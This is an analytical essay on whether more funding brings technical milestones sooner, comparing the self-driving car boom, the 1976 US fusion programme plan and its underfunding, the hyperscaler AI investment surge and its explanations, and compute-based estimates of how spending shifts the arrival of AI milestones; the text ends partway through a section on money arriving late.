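Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009. By 2016 carmakers and ride-hailing firms were announcing target dates. Ford promised a fleet of taxis without steering wheels by 2021. General Motors, which had just bought the start-up Cruise, planned to open a driverless service in 2019. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Lyft's president predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

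Companies then put large sums into self-driving cars. In February 2017 Ford promised $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a start-up only a few months old. A month later Intel agreed to pay about $15 billion for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. In 2019 Volkswagen agreed to put $2.6 billion into Argo, mostly by contributing its own self-driving unit. The investors clearly thought the goal was near, though carmakers also feared that Google would take over their business.

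They probably misjudged the distance because a self-driving car looks nearly finished long before it is. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. A car that needs human help once every thousand miles will impress passengers on a test ride, but it is nowhere near safe enough to drive alone. Most of the remaining work is handling rare situations, which demonstrations seldom include.

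Uber sold its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Ford and Volkswagen shut Argo AI in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Cruise carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco but stopped after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

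Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so service in one place arrived about when the optimists had predicted. Wide use has taken much longer. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 100,000 by August, according to an NBC News report that Human Progress reproduces. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* puts the figure at 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in spring 2026. Waymo has since announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore. Ten years after Lyft's prediction, it still provides only a small share of American taxi rides.

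The early money probably did not bring this date much closer. Waymo, the company that succeeded, had started seven years before the boom and took no outside investment until 2020. It received its largest sums after its cars were already carrying passengers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, committed another $5 billion in July 2024, and Waymo (2026) announced a $16 billion investment round in February 2026. This money is paying for expansion into more cities and will probably bring wide use sooner.

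Rivals' spending may have helped in less direct ways. It gave Alphabet a reason to keep spending, created customers for sensor makers and trained engineers who later moved between companies. But it also made those engineers more expensive and drew some of them away from the leader. In 2016 Uber bought a start-up founded by a senior engineer from Google's project, and Waymo then sued Uber over trade secrets. The boom might have brought driverless taxis forward by a year or two, or not at all, and there is little sign that Argo's billions did so.

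### The 1976 fusion plan

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. To do this in a power station, engineers have to heat hydrogen to around 100 million degrees and hold the resulting gas, called a plasma, in place long enough to react. In the late 1960s Soviet physicists reported unusually good results from the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the plasma. Laboratories around the world then dropped most other designs to build tokamaks. The oil crisis of 1973 made a new source of energy much more valuable.

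In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the American agency then in charge of fusion, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, its plan for a demonstration reactor. The reactor would be a power station good enough to serve as a model for commercial ones. The plan gives a separate arrival date for each of several budgets, so it is an early example of a forecast that treats the date as a result of spending. Costs are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 until the reactor starts up. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of years.

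| Programme | Reactor starts | Total cost ($bn) | Average per year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-of-effort research | perhaps never | – | – |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 | 580 |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 | 740 |
| Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 | 920 |
| Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | 20.1 | 1,550 |

The accelerated programme would cost about 60% more per year than the moderately expanding one and finish 12 years sooner. It would also cost less overall, mainly because the government would run the laboratories for fewer years. The maximum effort would cost almost 70% more per year than the accelerated programme and finish only about three years sooner. ERDA would spend nearly twice as much on construction, because it would build many more machines in parallel.

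The planners thought the date would depend on early results and the risk the government accepted, as well as on money. Under the aggressive programme, their reference case, they expected a tokamak reactor in 1998, but in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were poor. That ten-year range is almost as wide as the gap between the moderately expanding and accelerated programmes. ERDA also noted that the government could get a reactor sooner for the same money if it took more risk by building each machine before knowing whether the previous one worked.

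### What the government paid

Funding had already surged by then. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's table *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* shows that the federal budget for magnetic fusion rose from $100 million in 1971 to $667 million in 1977, in 1992 dollars. Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000) records that in the mid-1970s Congress began voting more money for fusion than the government had asked for. The tokamak had made fusion look closer and the oil crisis had made it more valuable, and the budget figures don't show how much of the increase was due to each.

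The US fusion budget peaked in 1977. In 1978 and 1979 it was slightly higher than the moderately expanding programme required, and from 1980 it was lower. In October 1980 President Carter signed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration reactor by about 2000, but the energy crisis was ending. Dean, who had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the government never carried out the law.

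From 1978 to 1998 the government spent about $4.6 billion on magnetic fusion, in 1978 dollars. That was 30% of what the aggressive programme needed by 1998 and about 42% of what the moderately expanding one would have used. Funding followed none of the paths ERDA had attached a date to, so the lack of a reactor does not prove the plan wrong. The planners had also warned that research at an arbitrary level of funding might never produce a power station.

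### Whether more money would have worked

In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan blames the delay mostly on money, arguing that the government funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for decades and that its budgets followed the price of oil, sometimes with a lag. Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre, so has an interest in larger budgets, but the figures fit this account fairly well.

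Herman (1990), in *Fusion*, reports that the scientists never gave lack of government funds as the reason they had no reactor. Herman accepts that bureaucratic conflict may have slowed them down but doubts that unlimited money would have solved the problem.

The machines that the government did pay for also ran late. ERDA expected its next large tokamak to start in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982. The budget for laser fusion, which the nuclear weapons programme funds, rose 2.7-fold in real terms between 1995 and 1999 as the government built the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California. In 2004 Dean wrote that the facility aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. It did so in December 2022. Laser fusion poses different problems from tokamaks, so this is only indirect evidence about the 1976 plan, but it shows that a well-funded fusion project can miss its date by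 about 12 years.

Robert Hirsch, who had started ERDA's planning in 1975, later decided that the government had been funding the wrong machine. In *Fusion Research with a Future* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), he and two co-authors argued that tokamaks running on the usual fuel could not lead to commercial power. They cited an estimate that the core of ITER, a planned international tokamak, would cost 30 times as much as the core of a fission reactor producing the same heat. Neutrons would also damage a tokamak's inner structure, so operators would have to shut the reactor down every few years and rebuild the inside by robot. They thought the rush to tokamaks had left other designs short of money, and estimated that fuels producing fewer neutrons had received probably much less than 1% of the funding.

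If they were right, full funding might have produced a demonstration reactor around 2000 that no electricity company wanted to copy. The government would have reached the milestone sooner without bringing commercial fusion much closer. ERDA had included other designs in its plan to guard against this, but as budgets fell in the 1980s, managers cut them to protect the tokamak. Lack of money probably explains why the government never built the reactor, but it seems much less likely that full funding would have delivered one by 1998 that utilities wanted.

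### Private money in the 2020s

Private investors have started a second surge in fusion funding. In 2021 the Fusion Industry Association counted just over $1.8 billion of private funding since the 1990s. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that companies raised almost $4.5 billion in the past year, 70% more than in the year before. The funding recorded in the association's six annual surveys totals $14.24 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

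As in the 1970s, investors have reason to think fusion is both closer and more valuable. Better superconducting magnets allow smaller tokamaks, and the National Ignition Facility has shown that ignition is possible. AI data centres also need a lot of electricity. EnergyNow (2025) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded of these companies, hopes to have a plant running in Virginia by the early 2030s, and that Google has agreed to buy power from it.

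Commonwealth is building a demonstration tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. Its chief executive said in August 2026 that the machine was about 80% complete (Trabish, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). As of June 2026, no private company had reached breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as it takes to heat the plasma (The Next Web, *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*, 2026).

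The industry's forecasts have hardly changed despite all this money. In 2021, just over two-thirds of the companies surveyed expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid in the 2030s. In 2026, 71% expected the first commercial plant by then. If the extra billions had sped up the work more than companies had planned, more of them should now be giving earlier dates. Perhaps they had counted on the money from the start, or perhaps it has mostly paid for more companies, since the survey covered 35 firms in 2021 and 56 in 2026. The companies also have good reason to give early dates because they need to attract investors.

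The dates also depend on money that nobody has promised yet. In the 2025 survey, companies said they would need another $77 billion in total to bring their first pilot plants into operation, about eight times what investors had committed. Raising that much would take 17 years at the 2026 rate. The first plant will need only a fraction of it, because the median company asked for $700 million and many will merge or fail. Still, the companies' forecasts would be more useful if they gave a date for each level of funding, as ERDA did in 1976.

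### How funders found out

Ford closed Argo AI six years after promising driverless taxis, and General Motors took more than eight years to give up on them. Both had named dates only a few years away, so their directors could see when they had missed them. ERDA's dates for fusion were 14 to 29 years ahead, too far off for Congress to check when it set each budget. By the early 1980s congressional committees were citing waits of 40 to 50 years, yet the budget was almost as high in 1984 as in 1977. Steep cuts began only in 1986, after the energy crisis had passed. This counts against the idea that spending is controlled by how close a goal looks.

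In 1996 Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third and told the Department of Energy to run fusion as a science programme, and the department's advisers dropped the target date for a reactor. In 1999 magnetic fusion received $202 million in 1992 dollars, less than a third of its 1977 peak but twice what it had received in 1971. In 2014 Congress provided $506 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reduce Fusion Energy Sciences Spending to FY 2008 Levels*, which was still less than half the 1977 budget after inflation. In self-driving cars, by contrast, most companies lost their funding, but Waymo went on to raise more than ever.

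In both self-driving and fusion, some of the work outlasted the companies and programmes that had paid for it. Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving engineers, began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. In 2018 Commonwealth spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the federal government had kept funding a medium-sized tokamak after the cuts of the 1990s.

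## AI investment and how far closeness explains it

Unlike fusion companies, which still have to persuade investors that an unfinished machine will work, AI companies already have products that sell. AI companies' spending could therefore reflect a belief that far stronger AI is near, or just the orders they already have. That belief probably explains part of the recent surge, but less than customer demand does. The two overlap because some of the biggest customers are AI laboratories that buy computing power to build much stronger systems.

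### What the firms spend

Analysts call the companies that run the largest networks of data centres "hyperscalers". The table compares the yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* with those Wachter and Wachter compiled for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts.

| Year | Vanguard ($bn) | Change on the year before | Wachter and Wachter ($bn) |
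|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | – | – |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% | – |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% | 155 |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | 150 |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | 226 |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | 381 |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% | 755 |
| 2027 | about 1,100 | about +40% | 1,090 |

The results that companies published in late October 2026 fit these forecasts. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They also expected to spend more over the whole year than they had in January:

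| | Plan for 2026, as of January ($bn) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

None of the four had given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion together.

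Analysts expect the growth to end soon after that. Vanguard's consensus figures stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The bank UBS expected growth of 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

Published totals for 2026 run from about $720 billion to $957 billion, mainly because they cover different companies. Fitzgerald counts four firms. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers five and gives a total of up to $828 billion. The highest total, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, comes from the research firm TrendForce and covers nine firms, four of them Chinese.

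Accounting differences also affect the totals. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so Wachter and Wachter's total for 2025 leaves out what those two firms spent in the second half of the year, when spending was climbing fast. That probably explains most of the gap between their $381 billion and Vanguard's $416 billion. Meta also counts some lease payments as capital expenditure, while Amazon and Alphabet don't.

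These totals include spending on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion that the company spent in the third quarter. If none of the firms' 2022 spending had gone on AI, and their other spending had stayed at that level, AI would account for about 80% of the 2026 total.

The totals also leave out some AI spending. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warn that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres that other companies have paid for. Meta, for example, is paying only a fifth of the $41 billion that two projects in Louisiana and Texas should cost, and will then rent the buildings.

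### The dip in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the next year the five firms together spent slightly less. In Wachter and Wachter's figures, the whole fall came from Amazon, which cut its spending by $11 billion after a period of heavy warehouse building, while the other four raised theirs from $91 billion to $97 billion.

Lead times probably account for much of the remaining delay. Epoch AI put the lead time for a $3 billion data centre at one to two years, so a firm that changed its mind about AI in early 2023 would have paid most of the bills in 2024 and 2025. The dip is therefore weak evidence against the spending premise, and yearly totals are a poor guide to when funders changed their minds.

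### Four explanations

A belief that far stronger AI is near, customer demand, fear of falling behind rivals, and easy finance or a bubble could each have caused the surge. They would lead firms to react differently to news:

| Explanation | What should raise spending | What should cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that far stronger AI is near | Signs that AI is improving faster than funders expected, even if sales are flat | Signs that the milestone is further off, even if sales are growing |
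| Customer demand today | Rising sales, and customers waiting for capacity | Idle data centres |
| Fear of falling behind | A rival's success or bigger budget | Rivals cutting back or dropping out |
| Easy finance or a bubble | Cheap loans and rising share prices | Higher interest rates and falling share prices |

A bubble can also result from the belief that stronger AI is near. If managers wrongly think it is two years away and build for it, people will later call the spending a bubble, but perceived closeness will still have raised it.

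### Customer demand

The firms' own accounts mostly support the explanation that demand is driving investment. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48%, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but it blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late.

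*Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) measures how positively American public companies talk about AI in their quarterly earnings calls, using transcripts from 2012 to the third quarter of 2025. Each call's score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words in sentences that mention AI, divided by the total number of sentences in the call. A firm counts as "AI-positive" in a given quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for the full period. By late 2025, almost a quarter of firms were AI-positive.

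Investment grew more slowly at AI-positive firms than at others in 2023, but about 25 percentage points faster in the first three quarters of 2025. AI-positive firms have accounted for all the growth in public companies' investment since early 2024, while investment by the rest has fallen slightly.

The optimism measured here has little to do with how close a milestone is, since an executive who reports strong demand for AI services scores as an optimist. The evidence that optimism raises investment may also be weaker than it looks. Firms that have just spent billions on AI have good reason to speak well of it, so the investment may come before the optimism.

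Investment by AI-positive firms grew 11% in 2025, and the largest of them, mainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points. Many smaller AI-positive firms hardly raised their investment. They rent AI capacity from the big firms, and the economists conclude that the big firms are building to meet this current and expected demand.

But some of that demand comes from companies that are themselves betting on far stronger AI. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on its promises to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with 5. (Companies measure data centres by the electrical power they draw.) They assume a cost of $12.5 billion a gigawatt, or almost $90 billion for all 7, and other estimates of the cost are up to three times higher.

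Amazon can treat these contracts as ordinary orders. Anthropic and OpenAI need some of the capacity to serve current customers and some to train stronger models that they hope will earn much more. Nobody outside the companies knows the split. So even if Amazon builds only for paying customers, part of its spending depends on what the two labs expect from future models.

### What gain would justify the money

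Wachter and Wachter infer what managers must believe from what their firms spend. They assume firms do not expect to lose money and calculate how much more productive AI must have become for the investment to break even.

In the model, a firm keeps adding data centres and chips until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover its cost, which is a 15% return for investors plus 25% a year for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. If AI becomes twice as productive, the most profitable stock of equipment also doubles. The growth in equipment therefore shows how large a productivity gain firms think they have made.

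The calculation needs only a few numbers. The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced the equipment that wore out that year. At 25% a year, the firms must have owned about $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2,452 billion, counting the forecasts. If the most profitable stock grows by a factor m, the firms have to pay for the expansion and for four years of replacement, and the sums balance when

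m = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69

The stock then has to grow from $620 billion to $1,669 billion. That takes $1,049 billion of new equipment, plus replacements of $155 billion in the first year and about $417 billion in each of the next three. Together these roughly equal the firms' total spending.

The 2027 figure, which is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, makes up 44% of that total. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the gain would still be about 2.4-fold, so the result does not depend heavily on that estimate. However, it does depend on the firms being right, and Wachter and Wachter point out that managers may be too optimistic, as they were when telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Firms in a winner-take-all race may also overbuild, because each plans to win a market that they can't all win.

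To account for the race between firms, they repeat the calculation for each firm, assuming it is the only survivor. The implied gain is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. Each firm would need a large gain even if it captured the whole market for what it built.

None of this shows that firms are responding to an approaching milestone. Wachter and Wachter assume that the gain came before 2024 and that until 2028 firms expect no other. They also assume that from 2028 firms have a 50% chance each year of another gain of the same size. In the model, that prospect alone raises the most profitable stock of equipment by 78%, from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, before any further gain arrives.

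If firms already thought in 2024 that another leap was likely, a smaller past gain would explain the same spending. In the same model, a past gain of 1.9-fold plus a 50% chance each year of another 1.9-fold gain justifies as much investment as a past gain of 2.7-fold with no further gain expected. We therefore can't tell from spending data alone whether a firm thinks another leap is likely or is only catching up with the last one.

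The paper's range of forecasts comes from the assumed 50%, not from the spending. There is a 25% chance of no further gain by 2030, in which case AI adds about 5% to GDP. There is a 50% chance of one more gain, which would bring the total to about 20%, and a 25% chance of two, for a total of 58%. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty and because published forecasts of powerful AI disagree widely. Even their lowest figure is well above estimates based on which tasks AI can do. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

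### What executives say about closeness

People who run AI laboratories give the earliest dates for advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" could exist as early as 2026, with millions of copies working at once. In February 2026 he moved the date to about 2028. Elon Musk predicted in May 2026 that digital intelligence would exceed that of all humans combined within five years. Two days later his company SpaceX, which plans to put AI data centres in orbit, filed to sell shares to the public.

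These forecasts don't match the spending very well. Amodei's date was about two years away in both 2024 and 2026, yet the five firms' annual spending more than tripled in that time. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the economy Amodei describes would need about three more 2.7-fold gains, while the firms' spending up to 2027 makes sense without any. Either the people who control the largest budgets expect much less than Amodei does, or they would spend more if they could get the chips, buildings and power.

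Wider opinion did shift toward AGI being closer, which fits the idea that closeness drives investment. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI's arrival moved from about 2060 to about 2028 over the four years to March 2026. But the products that changed forecasters' minds also brought in customers, so the investment may partly reflect demand for those products.

The best evidence comes from Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that some people expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a few years, while others expected it to take five to seven years or longer. He argued that Meta should build computing capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta could use the extra capacity in its existing business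 or build more slowly for a while.

Zuckerberg, who controls one of the largest AI budgets, gives the possibility that the milestone is close as a reason to spend more and sooner. He did not say that the early date was likely, but a modest chance of it can be enough to raise spending if a firm would lose a great deal by being unprepared and little by having spare capacity.

Other executives justify their budgets differently. By Fitzgerald's count, nobody said "superintelligence" on Amazon's or Alphabet's earnings calls in October 2026. That is only weak evidence of what the executives believe, since investors on such calls mostly want to hear about sales.

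Analysts also do not seem to expect investment to surge as powerful AI gets close. Vanguard's consensus forecast is flat from 2027. It should climb steeply towards 2028 or 2030 if analysts thought that powerful AI would arrive around then and that firms would spend more as it approached. Amodei, by contrast, expects the industry to be spending trillions a year by 2028 or 2029.

### Rivals and finance

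Rivalry is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because firms that raise their budgets together may be reacting to one another or to growth in the market they share. In Grossman and Shapiro's model of a race, a firm speeds up when its rival catches up, but the hyperscalers' spending totals have risen too steadily to show such reactions.

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and, unlike Microsoft, has no queue of cloud customers, yet it plans to spend about five times as much in 2026 as it did in 2023. It does use AI to sell advertisements, and it has launched a personal AI agent, Muse, which it describes as very expensive to run and expects to make profitable later. Still, existing demand seems to explain less of Meta's spending than of the other companies' spending, so rivalry and Zuckerberg's optimistic case may explain more of it.

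Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". A monopolist could probably spread it out, but Amazon's customers can rent from Microsoft or Google instead, so it has to build when they want the capacity. Rivalry may therefore affect how fast the firms spend more than the total they spend.

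Easy finance explains little of the early surge, since the largest firms could pay for it from their profits. They are becoming less able to do so. The four firms' free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in. Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of the cash its business generated, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

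American interest rates rose in late summer 2026, but the large firms still promised to spend more in 2027. If cheap borrowing had been the main cause of the surge, they should have started to cut back. Borrowing costs matter more for the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent them out.

The size of the boom is still a reason to worry about a bubble. Wachter and Wachter put the five firms' 2026 spending at 2.4% of American GDP, though some of the money goes abroad. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s, and a crash followed.

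### The fall in share prices in autumn 2026

A sharp fall in share prices should help to separate the explanations. If prices fell because investors lost faith in the technology, the belief that it was close had been holding them up. If firms cut their budgets when their shares fell, finance had been driving the spending.

In an early, small fall in September, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 147 points, well under 1%, after heads of AI companies called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Executives who want to slow down presumably think AI is becoming powerful quickly, but investors seem to have worried more about the slowdown than they welcomed that sign of progress.

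The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October and then fell. On 29 October Alphabet lost almost 13%, its worst day ever, after reporting negative free cash flow and a sharp slowdown in search advertising. Some investors feared that AI was taking business from Google's search engine, a fear that assumes the technology works. Amazon dropped about 7% after its results. Microsoft rose about 4% after beating forecasts for sales and profit and spending less than analysts predicted.

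The largest fall followed the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters backed candidates and ballot measures aimed at restricting data centres. Two days later the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, fell 5.9% at one point, losing more than $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors feared that local opposition would delay construction, that neoclouds could not raise enough money, and that the returns would not justify the cost. One fund manager said the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI" but did not doubt that AI would transform the world.

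The pattern of losses also suggests that investors were not giving up on the technology. Chip and data-centre companies lost the most that day, with AMD down 15%, CoreWeave 12% and Nvidia 9%. Amazon fell 2.5%, and Alphabet and Microsoft about 2% each. If investors had decided that AI would disappoint, shares in these three firms, which had bet hundreds of billions on it, should have fallen much further. The losses fit better with a fear that the three would build less, which would hurt their suppliers most.

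The falls had not visibly changed the largest firms' plans by early December. Amazon published its results on the evening of Alphabet's record fall, yet it kept its 2026 budget and still promised more for 2027. This is a limited test, because a company can hardly redraw its budget in a few hours and only two months of the year remained. Long contracts also make spending slow to change, and Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. None of the four was due to report again until early 2027.

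There were smaller signs of caution. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-centre projects that neoclouds were building for it. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* that Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was considering building outside the United States. The analyst Dan Ives still expected the industry to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but now thought growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk.

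So far, the sell-off counts against easy finance as the main cause of the hyperscalers' spending. It doesn't count against that explanation for the neoclouds, whose shares had lost half their value or more since the October record. The sell-off is weak evidence on whether closeness drives investment, because the news that moved prices was about politics, costs and returns, and hardly at all about how far off stronger AI is. A cut in investment in 2028 would also be hard to interpret. Soto and colleagues note that slower investment could mean that firms have met demand, expect lower returns or find it harder to borrow.

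If voters stop a large share of the planned data centres, researchers will learn little from the cut about why firms invest, but they will have a rare chance to see whether less money delays a milestone.

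## How much sooner extra money brings an AI milestone

Nobody has yet cut AI spending deeply enough to show how much later a milestone would come without the money, so estimates rely mostly on calculations of effective compute. By these calculations, a laboratory that doubles its budget once reaches a milestone three years away a few months sooner. If the whole industry froze its budgets, the same milestone would come at least two years late and possibly eight, depending on how much of the progress in algorithms comes from spending. These figures overstate the effect of money because they assume that researchers can immediately use every extra dollar as computing power.

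### Where the growth comes from

Effective compute grows with spending, chip performance per dollar and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that each year the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or 2.8-fold progress a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3-fold, and Dario Amodei guessed about 4-fold. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold from the growth in time horizons that compute doesn't explain. Their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement with the other estimates may be partly luck.

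The three factors multiply, so their powers of ten add, which makes them easier to work with. A tenfold rise is one power of ten, and a 2.5-fold rise is 0.40 of a power of ten.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Powers of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5-fold | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.17 |
| Algorithms | 2.8- to 4-fold | 0.45–0.60 |
| Together | 15- to 21-fold | 1.2–1.3 |

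### An illustrative milestone

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times (three powers of ten) more effective compute than developers use today. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, that would make the tasks an AI can complete about 23 times longer, roughly from a day's work to a month's. Suppose also that each year spending adds 0.40 powers of ten, hardware 0.15 and algorithms 0.45. These illustrative round numbers are a little below current estimates. They add up to one power of ten a year, so the milestone arrives in three years.

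| Spending on training | Years to the milestone | Final budget (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 5.0 | 1 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 3.0 | 16 |
| Doubles at once, then grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.7 | 24 |
| Grows 6.3-fold a year | 2.1 | 52 |

The current growth in spending brings the milestone two years sooner than a flat budget would. Doubling that growth rate, from 0.40 to 0.80 powers of ten a year, brings it only another ten months sooner, and the budget at that point is more than three times as large.

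The time saved by a one-off budget increase is the number of powers of ten it adds, divided by the yearly total. When that total is one, doubling the budget adds 0.30 and saves 0.30 years, a little under four months. A tenfold increase saves a year. The same increase saves less time when chips and algorithms are improving quickly, because the field would soon have made the same progress anyway.

### When better algorithms cost money

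So far the example has algorithms improving at the same rate regardless of budget, although the experiments behind those improvements also use chips. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. In one calculation, they assume that training uses only a tenth of the total.

They borrow a standard economic model of research, in which, after a period of adjustment,

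growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra experiments, and β measures how quickly each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Their ratio, λ/β, measures the returns to research effort. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, so a company that multiplied its research inputs by ten would eventually make its algorithms about nine times as efficient. If it stopped increasing those inputs, progress would slow. Chip companies faced the same problem and raised research effort 18-fold to keep Moore's law going.

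Research also needs people. In the OpenAI estimate, researchers get about two-thirds of the weight and compute gets one-third. OpenAI's staff was growing 1.6-fold a year. The next table recalculates the example under three assumptions. In the middle column, staff keeps growing at that rate even if spending on chips does not.

| Spending on chips | Algorithms improve anyway | Algorithms need chips and staff | Algorithms need chips alone |
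|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 5.0 years | 7.3 years | 11.0 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Grows 6.3-fold a year | 2.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Under this assumption, a freeze delays the milestone by four to eight years instead of two. The 11-year figure is probably too high, because a frozen budget still pays for the same number of experiments each year, and progress slows only as improvements get harder to find. Allowing for that might bring it down to about nine years. The assumption changes the effect of faster spending less than the effect of a freeze, because faster spending could save at most three years.

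Whitfill and colleagues conclude that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast, or about 45% more slowly if the company keeps hiring. Using OpenAI's own projections, they calculate a four-year delay for an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time, and a seven-year delay for one that completes them 80% of the time. The second delay is longer because a more reliable AI would arrive later in any case, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower compute growth. They also found weak signs of diminishing returns to compute. If returns do diminish, even a one-week time horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

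More recent data do not fit strict proportionality. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is about twice as fast on a log scale, but Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute at a steady fivefold a year since 2020. The post predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success, takes a sizable share of compute spending. That implies part of the acceleration came from a one-time shift of compute into a neglected method.

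### Money that arrives late

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because of lead times. Investors will not commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once when returns are so uncertain. They will probably raise spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see what each step earns before paying for the next. Each step also has a longer lead time than the last.

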